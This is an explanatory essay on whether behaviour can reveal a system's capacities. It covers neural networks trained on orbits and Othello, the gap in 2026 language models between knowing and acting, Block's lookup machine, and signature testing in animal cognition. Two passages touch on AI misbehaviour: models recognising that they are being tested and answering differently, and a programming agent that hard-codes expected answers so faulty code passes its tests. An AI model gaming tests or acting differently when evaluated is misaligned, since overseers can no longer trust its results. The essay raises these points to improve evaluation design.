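In a more direct test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network to predict the gravitational force between a planet and its sun. They then used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law behind its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems, which they call galaxies.

| Source of the predictions | Force is proportional to |
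|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Network, galaxy 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| Network, galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| Network, galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| Network, galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Network, galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The formulas for galaxies 2, 3 and 5 leave out the distance, and their values can only vary between about 0.54 and 1. Under Newton's law, doubling the distance reduces the force to a quarter. The method recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions for all five galaxies, so it can find the law when the predictions follow it.

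Vafa and colleagues say the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. This goes further than the evidence, because the predictions for all five galaxies came from the same fine-tuned network. If its predictions follow no simple law, a search for formulas will probably return a different, poorly fitting formula for each sample. The experiment shows convincingly that the network predicted orbits accurately without learning Newton's law, but the formulas are weak evidence of what it learned instead.

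Their results on the board game Othello are more informative about this. Networks trained on sequences of moves almost always predicted legal moves, but when they learned new tasks, they tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same moves. Networks that had to reconstruct the board often produced an incorrect board that still allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The networks had apparently learned as much about the board as they needed to predict moves.

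A network can do poorly on this test and still have learned something useful for other tasks. Training on Othello left the transformer's R score almost unchanged, at 0.70 compared with 0.71 before, but lowered its D score from 0.84 to 0.62, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Its inductive bias had therefore moved away from the board. Yet when it learned to judge which colour had more tiles, it reached 96% accuracy, compared with 75% without the Othello training.

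The team also ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training text must have included Newton's law many times. Each model received a planet's position at 450 moments and the force at 10 of them, and had to predict the remaining forces. Because the masses were constant, a model could have used the inverse-square law to calculate every missing value from a single known one. Most of the predictions were poor. However, the prompt did not say that the numbers were forces, so the models may have failed to recognise the problem rather than to apply the law. Telling them what the numbers were would distinguish these explanations.

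### Kepler or Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the network failed to work out the force because of how Vafa's team encoded the positions. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 separate tokens, and the network had to learn from scratch which tokens stood for nearby values. It learned this only roughly, and without accurate distances it could not have worked out the force.

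Liu and colleagues trained new networks on the coordinates themselves, with noise added to make the predictions more stable. They then examined the networks with linear probes like those used on the Sokoban network. A network given the last 100 positions represented the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). A network given only the last two positions represented the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well. Predicting the next position with Newton's laws requires only the last two, while fitting an ellipse requires more.

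The network with the longer context also predicted orbits more accurately. Training for accurate prediction can therefore favour Kepler's solution over Newton's, so a network that fails a test for Newtonian mechanics may still have learned a good theory of orbits.

This only partly answers Vafa and colleagues. The new simulations had a single planet and the same gravitational strength throughout, so the force depended only on the planet's position. The probes also do not show that the network used the force to make its predictions. To show that the two-position network had learned something like Newton's laws, researchers would have to fine-tune it on new tasks and see whether it extrapolated as those laws predict.

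### Results from 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated the potemkin experiment with models from 2026, so evidence on whether the gap has narrowed comes from other tests. Reasoning before acting seems to help. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compared whether models judged that a task needed an external tool with whether they then used one. The ordinary version of Qwen3-235B judged correctly but acted wrongly more often than it judged wrongly but acted correctly, by 42.58 percentage points. For the reasoning version, the difference was 1.96 points.

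*Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested two small OpenAI models on choosing strategies in a simulated market and found some progress from GPT-4.1-mini to GPT-5-mini. GPT-4.1-mini described a correct strategy about 30% of the time but almost never carried one out. In the best condition, GPT-5-mini described a correct strategy 25.9% of the time and carried one out equally often, and the paper concludes that the gap between describing and acting had closed. But its table still gives a gap of 14.8%, apparently because the model did not always carry out the strategies it had described correctly, a mismatch that equal averages can hide.

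Other gaps remain large. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could recognise a character's mental state and then use it to predict or judge the character's behaviour. On one set of stories, a Llama model recognised the mental state 99.4% of the time but answered only 27.5% of the questions about behaviour correctly. On another set, no model's gap exceeded 8.5 percentage points. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) studied cancer treatment decisions and found that models mentioned the correct next step but chose something else in 3.1% to 9.1% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest gap, partly because it committed to a treatment more readily, though the treatment was often wrong.

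When a model judges a situation correctly but still performs badly, it can also be hard to tell whether it failed to act on its judgement or the situation was too difficult. In *STOCKTAKE* (2026), models managed a simulated inventory. Claude Sonnet 5 ran out of stock in 34% of the difficult weeks in which it had correctly diagnosed the problem, compared with 19% of those in which it had not. Presumably the diagnoses did not cause the shortages, and the more severe problems were both easier to notice and harder to fix.

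In *TwinLab-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents in simulated laboratories, agents seldom failed to act on their stated plans. They earned 87% of the available marks for decisions they had stated fully in their plans. In 9 of the 11 cases where they lost the marks for a stated decision, they had carried it out as planned but then misread the results or reported them badly. Claude Opus 5.5 failed mostly because it made poor experimental decisions, often accepting an explanation without a test that could have ruled it out. For example, when a sugar measurement came out about 30% too low, it checked the pipettes with water and dismissed them as the cause. It never tested the one-microlitre transfer, which was delivering only about 70% of the sample.

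Models can also follow a rule more reliably than they can answer questions about it. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) found that models tend to assign higher probabilities to grammatical sentences more reliably than they can judge grammar when asked. Many people likewise speak a language fluently without being able to explain its rules. For Gemma 3 models without post-training, the difference between the two measures in the best-documented languages fell from 47 percentage points in the smallest model to 7 in the largest.

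These results suggest that the gap has narrowed for some models and tasks, particularly where a model can reason first and the action is simple. They do not show how much better a 2026 model would do on the original 32 concepts. To measure that, researchers would need to write new examples of the same concepts, since newer models may have trained on the published questions, and this time test people on them as well.

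## Whether behaviour alone can identify a capacity

The experiments with crows, apes and language models each tested a capacity against a few rival explanations. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that behaviour could never rule out every rival, because a machine with no intelligence could in principle behave exactly like a person.

### A machine that looks up its replies

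Block argued against the view that anything that can reply sensibly to whatever one says to it is intelligent. He imagined programmers who list every conversation that people could type in an hour and in which one speaker always makes sense. To keep this speaker consistent, they might write the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When a tester types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the tester answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth sentence of one of them.

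Block imagines a machine that could hold an hour-long conversation on any subject because its programmers had worked out all its replies in advance. He argues that it has no more intelligence than a toaster, and concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

Signature tests would be no better than success tests at exposing this machine. If the programmers copy Aunt Bertha faithfully, their list will include her mistakes and biases. The machine is then as likely as Aunt Bertha to produce any given pattern of replies, so the likelihood ratio is 1 for any test that fits into an hour.

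Nobody could build Block's machine, because it would have to store too many conversations. Block considers an estimate that there are 10^30 grammatical English sentences of 20 words, supposes that 10^15 of them make sense, and allows 100 sentences per conversation. This gives (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block says his argument only needs the machine to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. But someone who wants to know how an actual crow or language model works can ignore a machine that could not exist.

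In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber calculated how soon a machine that looks up its replies in a table of all possible conversations would run out of storage. English text carries about one bit of information per character, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible conversations, so a complete table would exceed the storage capacity of the universe after a short exchange. Shieber's first, generous estimate of that capacity was 10^200 bits. More recent physics suggests about 10^120, and he also checked what would happen if the first estimate were wrong by a factor of 10^1000.

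| Storage available in the universe | Longest conversation a complete table could cover | Time at 200 words a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 10^120 bits | about 80 words | 24 seconds |
| 10^200 bits | about 140 words | 42 seconds |
| 10^1200 bits | about 800 words | 4 minutes |

A smaller table could still pass if it happened to contain the conversations that the tester tried. Shieber shows that this kind of luck soon becomes negligible. If a machine can respond sensibly in at most half of all possible conversations, and the tester picks k of them at random, then

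P(sensible replies in more than 75% of them) < e^(−k/16)

For 100 conversations, this is about 1 in 500. For 1,000, it is about 1 in 10^27.

Real testers, however, ask common or published questions rather than choosing at random from all possible conversations. A program can store answers to many of these questions. So the limits on storage rule out a machine that has memorised everything, but not a program that combines some memorised answers with general tricks. Block himself suggests such a hybrid, which would borrow its tricks from a program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone mentioned their father, Weizenbaum's program might ask what else came to mind when they thought of him.

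*On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) states that the table in this argument must be exhaustive and cannot rely on "some vaguely imagined set of tricks". Such tricks fail on some inputs, so signature tests can expose them. For example, a tester who suspects that a program responds to key words can use the same words in a sentence that calls for a different answer.

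Shieber claims only that Block's machine is no reason to deny that passing a conversation test proves intelligence, not that passing does prove it. His calculation also does not apply to another of Block's examples, a computer that works out what a person would type by simulating every particle in their body. This computer needs no table that grows with the conversation. Block thinks it would arguably not be intelligent either, but the example is less convincing because the simulation reproduces the person's own brain processes step by step.

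*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the lookup machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. This argument works only if the machine's use of language differs from a person's in some way other than its replies, since Block can stipulate that the replies are the same.

### What signature testing can add

In *Old ideas, new twist*, a talk on signature testing, Sepehr Razavi doubts that other researchers were unaware of the problems the method addresses. He argues that some of the more conclusive studies, such as the 2016 experiment in which apes watched a man and King Kong, had already narrowed the hypotheses in the way that Taylor and colleagues later recommended. He also doubts that signature testing can overcome the stronger version of the many-to-one problem.

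The ape experiment supports him on both points. It ruled out two simpler strategies six years before the paper that named the method, but it could not show whether the apes were attributing beliefs or following a rule about where people search.

The first criticism is minor, because a method can be good even if careful researchers were already using it, and many other studies still measured only success. The second is more serious. In a weak version of the many-to-one problem, several proposed mechanisms fit the results so far, and a better experiment can distinguish between them. In a strong version, as in the logical problem about apes and belief, some further mechanism will fit any results, so more experiments cannot solve the problem.

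The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same is true in every science, though it considers the problem especially noticeable in research on minds. It cites the philosopher Julian Reiss, who holds that the support for a hypothesis depends on how many alternatives researchers have eliminated and how plausible those were. By this standard, a behavioural signature can provide strong support without excluding every conceivable alternative, but a plausible new alternative can still change the conclusion considerably.

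### Patterns learned from people

Researchers usually learn which patterns of behaviour accompany a capacity by studying people, which can make the reasoning circular. If psychologists assume that a human error comes from reasoning about causes, and then treat the same error in a crow as evidence that crows reason about causes, their conclusion depends on an untested assumption about people. Shettleworth notes that simple, unconscious processes play an unexpectedly large part in human behaviour, so people and crows might make the error for the same simple reason. The philosopher Cameron Buckner adds that people have an inflated view of their own abilities, and that comparing animals with this ideal is unfair. Giving people the same test makes the comparison fairer, but does not remove the circularity.

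A system could also have the capacity in a form that does not produce the human pattern. Block gives the example of Martians who talk, trade and publish research with us but process information very differently. One reasoning machine might apply rules directly to English sentences, while another might first translate them into a logical language, which makes the rules simpler but adds the work of translating. Both machines could reason well but would probably be slow at different things and make different mistakes. Block thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call the Martians unintelligent because of such a difference.

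This possibility weakens the evidence from a missing pattern more than the evidence from a pattern that is present. Take an error pattern that appears 60% of the time in people with the capacity and 5% of the time under a rival mechanism. Suppose that in an unfamiliar species there is only a one-in-three chance that the capacity, if present, takes the human form, and that any other form produces the error just 5% of the time. The probability of the pattern given the capacity is then

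(1/3 × 0.6) + (2/3 × 0.05) = 0.23

A researcher who starts from even odds should be 82% confident in the capacity after seeing the pattern, compared with 92% if the capacity always took the human form. If the pattern is absent, the researcher should be 45% confident, compared with 30% using the human figures, so its absence is almost no evidence against the capacity. With language models, the presence of a human pattern is weak evidence too, because they can copy it from text.

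In research on image recognition, it is easy to confuse whether a system can recognise objects with whether it does so as people do. Voudouris and colleagues describe neural networks that sometimes identify objects more accurately than people do, but fail when someone alters the picture in ways that people cannot see. The networks rely mostly on textures and other superficial features. This is good evidence for Voudouris and colleagues' view that the networks do not recognise objects as people do. Whether they can recognise objects in some other way depends on how reliable the ability must be to count as recognition.

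The best way to avoid the circularity is to derive signatures from what a mechanism has to do. Neilands and colleagues could predict without human data that crows should prefer heavy blocks if they understand force. Apperly and Butterfill likewise derived their signature limit from what a record of an object's location cannot represent. Such predictions can still be wrong, but they do not assume that other minds resemble human ones.

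### When the test is at fault

Early experiments suggested that dogs cannot keep track of hidden objects. The experimenter put a reward in a container, moved the container behind a screen, left the reward there and showed the dog that the container was empty. A dog that had tracked the reward should have looked behind the screen, but dogs did not do so reliably. Voudouris and colleagues report that later research found the container distracted the dogs, which tracked it instead of the reward. Studies using several other measures now suggest that dogs understand that hidden objects continue to exist.

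Language models have had a comparable problem with large numbers. They process text in tokens, and a common number such as 100 may be a single token. Suppose a model's text is divided into groups of up to three digits, starting from the left, so that 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7, while 89012 becomes 890 and 12. To add these numbers, the model cannot simply combine the last groups, because one has a single digit and the other has two. It might therefore give wrong answers even if it could add numbers that were grouped more conveniently. According to Voudouris and colleagues, performance improves greatly when researchers reduce this problem.

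Psychologists and linguists describe such cases by distinguishing competence from performance. Competence is what a system's mechanisms are capable of, while performance is what the system does, given its memory, attention, motivation and circumstances. Noam Chomsky, for example, holds that people's mechanisms for understanding language could handle a sentence of any length, and that people fail to understand very long sentences because of limited memory, distraction or boredom.

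Block points out that this distinction already involves a claim about internal structure. Anyone who says that people could understand endless sentences if they had unlimited memory is assuming that memory and language are separate enough for one to change without the other, and they may not be. Behaviour can still provide evidence for such a claim when researchers can remove the supposed obstacle. If a container distracts dogs, they should do better without it, and if a model makes errors because of how digits are grouped, it should do better when the groups line up.

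Without such a prediction, researchers can keep blaming the test and never accept that a capacity is absent. When chimpanzees failed some tests of whether they know what others can see, researchers blamed unnatural situations or poor design instead of giving up the hypothesis that chimpanzees have this capacity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a second kind of underdetermination, in which a result conflicts with a hypothesis but researchers cannot tell whether to reject the hypothesis or one of their assumptions about the experiment. Changing the assumptions was reasonable in this case because it led to new experiments that the chimpanzees could also have failed.

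### Small samples and vague theories

Small samples make failures even harder to interpret. Suppose that an experiment would give a significant result 80% of the time if the animals have the capacity, and 5% of the time if they do not. A significant result then has a likelihood ratio of 16 and a non-significant one a ratio of 0.21. If there are so few animals that the experiment detects the capacity only 30% of the time, these ratios become 6 and 0.74, so a significant result is weaker evidence for the capacity and a non-significant one is hardly any evidence against it.

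Unpublished studies further distort the evidence. In a survey of 210 researchers in comparative cognition, the median respondent had published or expected to publish 80% of their studies, and 29 respondents gave negative or uninteresting results as a reason for not publishing. About 79% disagreed that the field had done enough replications. When a replication fails, researchers can often point to a difference in procedure, which may be the real cause or only an excuse. Registering the methods in advance helps, as in the crow experiment with three useful tools, and so do collaborations such as ManyPrimates.

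In *Towards a Mature Science of Other Minds*, Beasley (2023) argues that research on animal minds has a more fundamental problem than replication. He says the field is caught in a "validity cycle" caused by weak theories, underspecified hypotheses and experiments whose results fit more than one explanation.

Research on planning illustrates how these causes can sustain each other. If a theory of planning doesn't specify what an animal must represent, the hypothesis that jays plan for tomorrow makes no exact prediction. Experimenters then test something the hypothesis loosely suggests, as in the breakfast experiment, and get a result that compensatory caching explains equally well. Such a result doesn't show how to make the theory more precise, so the next experiment starts from much the same hypothesis.

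Beasley examines four proposed remedies: working from the bottom up, dividing capacities into dimensions, stating theories formally, and looking for signatures. He finds shortcomings in all four and recommends pursuing modified versions of them together. Looking for signatures could hardly be enough without the others, since a researcher needs a fairly exact theory to work out what pattern a capacity should produce.

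### Tests that a model recognises

A language model may recognise a test and respond differently as a result. In the 2026 experiments by Kharlapenko and colleagues, for example, QwQ recognised the planning puzzle Blocksworld even though its terms had been replaced with random strings, and translated them back. A researcher who looked only at its answers might have thought it was working out unfamiliar rules.

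A model might detect from the style of a question that it is being tested, even if it does not recognise the particular puzzle, and then answer more carefully than it would in ordinary use. Its success would still be evidence of competence, since it has to be able to solve the problem, but the test would be a poor guide to what it usually does. Recognising a famous experiment is more damaging to a signature test, because the model may reproduce the published error along with the other results.

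To check for this, researchers can present the same problem both as an obvious test and as part of an ordinary request. If the pattern appears equally in both, recognising the test probably did not cause it. *Position* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) describes a system that could help with the second version by intercepting web pages on their way to an AI agent and changing selected details, such as a product's price or rating. In a shopping experiment, current agents were far more sensitive than people to every detail the experimenters changed. Because the rest of the site is unchanged, such a test may be harder to recognise than a written question, although this would need checking too.

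### Profiles instead of verdicts

Some of the difficulty comes from asking only whether an animal has a capacity. Starzak and Gray (2021) propose describing causal understanding along several dimensions, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Animals can differ in what kinds of causal information they pick up, where they get it, how they process and combine it, and how flexibly they use it. Association might then explain how an animal acquires the information, while some other process explains how the animal combines it.

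The results of the breeze and stone-dropping experiments with New Caledonian crows seem to conflict if one has to decide whether crows understand weight, but a profile can record separately that crows pick up information about weight and that they may not always use it. Each entry in a profile still needs evidence, but several mechanisms could produce the behaviour behind it.

Sometimes people need a yes or no answer, for example to decide which animals a welfare law should protect. Birch argues that the standard of evidence in such cases should depend on the consequences of being wrong. He has proposed protecting a whole order of animals if at least one species in it shows at least one credible indicator of sentience. Michael Woodruff considers this standard too lenient and wants many more independent indicators. Rachael Brown, one of the philosophers who proposed signature testing, considers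 Birch's standard too strict in some cases, because several weak signs that point the same way might be enough even if none is convincing alone.

### The case for behavioural tests

*Position* argues that researchers should evaluate AI agents as they would other behaving systems, by observing them and systematically changing their surroundings. In one of its examples, learned controllers for walking robots use sensors to adjust their movements, whereas a very simple controller repeats a rhythm without using them. The two get similar scores on standard tests, but adding noise to the sensors reveals the difference, because the learned controllers get much worse while the simple one performs as before.

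Cherep and colleagues state the idea formally. Let π be an agent's policy, M(π) its score and φ(π) some property of interest, such as its strategy. The score fails to identify the property if there are two policies for which

M(π_A) = M(π_B) but φ(π_A) ≠ φ(π_B)

A behavioural test based on agents' sequences of actions should give different results for two agents that reach the same outcome in different ways. For example, two programming agents might both make faulty code pass its tests, one by repairing the fault and the other by hard-coding the expected answers. Their edits would show which agent had done which.

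This defence works only for properties that affect what an agent would do in some situation. If Block's machine and Aunt Bertha would give the same replies in every possible conversation, they have the same policy, so B must give the same result for both, however they differ internally. Cherep and colleagues can accept this limit because they are mainly concerned with strategies and robustness, which do affect behaviour in some situations. But someone who wants to know whether a monkey represents its own uncertainty may be asking about a difference that never affects behaviour.

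### Evidence from inside

Halina endorses signature testing but argues that research on animal minds should draw more on neuroscience and biology. Internal evidence can distinguish mechanisms that produce the same behaviour. Anyone who opened Block's machine would find the stored conversations, and researchers who looked inside the Sokoban networks found plans even in a network that could not benefit from extra time.

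Evolutionary history can also change how probable an explanation is before the experiment. Humans and chimpanzees had a common ancestor 6 to 8 million years ago, so when they behave alike, they may well have inherited the same mechanism. Scrub-jays and cuttlefish both appear to remember what they ate, where and when, but their lineages separated more than 550 million years ago. If both have this kind of memory, it probably evolved independently, so there is less reason to expect it to work the same way in both.

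Internal evidence can also fit more than one explanation. For example, the experiments that inactivated parts of the prefrontal cortex suggest that a separate process evaluates a monkey's first judgement, but they do not show whether this process represents the monkey's own state of mind. Cherep and colleagues argue that studying an artificial network's internal workings can support strong claims about what causes what inside it, but that it is hard to turn these claims into descriptions of behaviour that hold in other situations. They therefore suggest using behavioural tests to find a pattern and internal evidence to explain how the system produces it.

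Researchers also have to decide what would count as finding the capacity. Block was certain that his machine lacked intelligence once he knew how it worked, but he admitted that he could not say much about the "richness" of processing it lacked. That gap hardly matters for a lookup table, but it matters a great deal for a brain or a large network, because the mechanism will be complicated and people may disagree about what to call it. Bush and colleagues had specified what a planner must do and could check each condition inside their Sokoban network, so they could conclude that it plans. Researchers have not agreed on comparable conditions for representing a belief or monitoring one's own memory.
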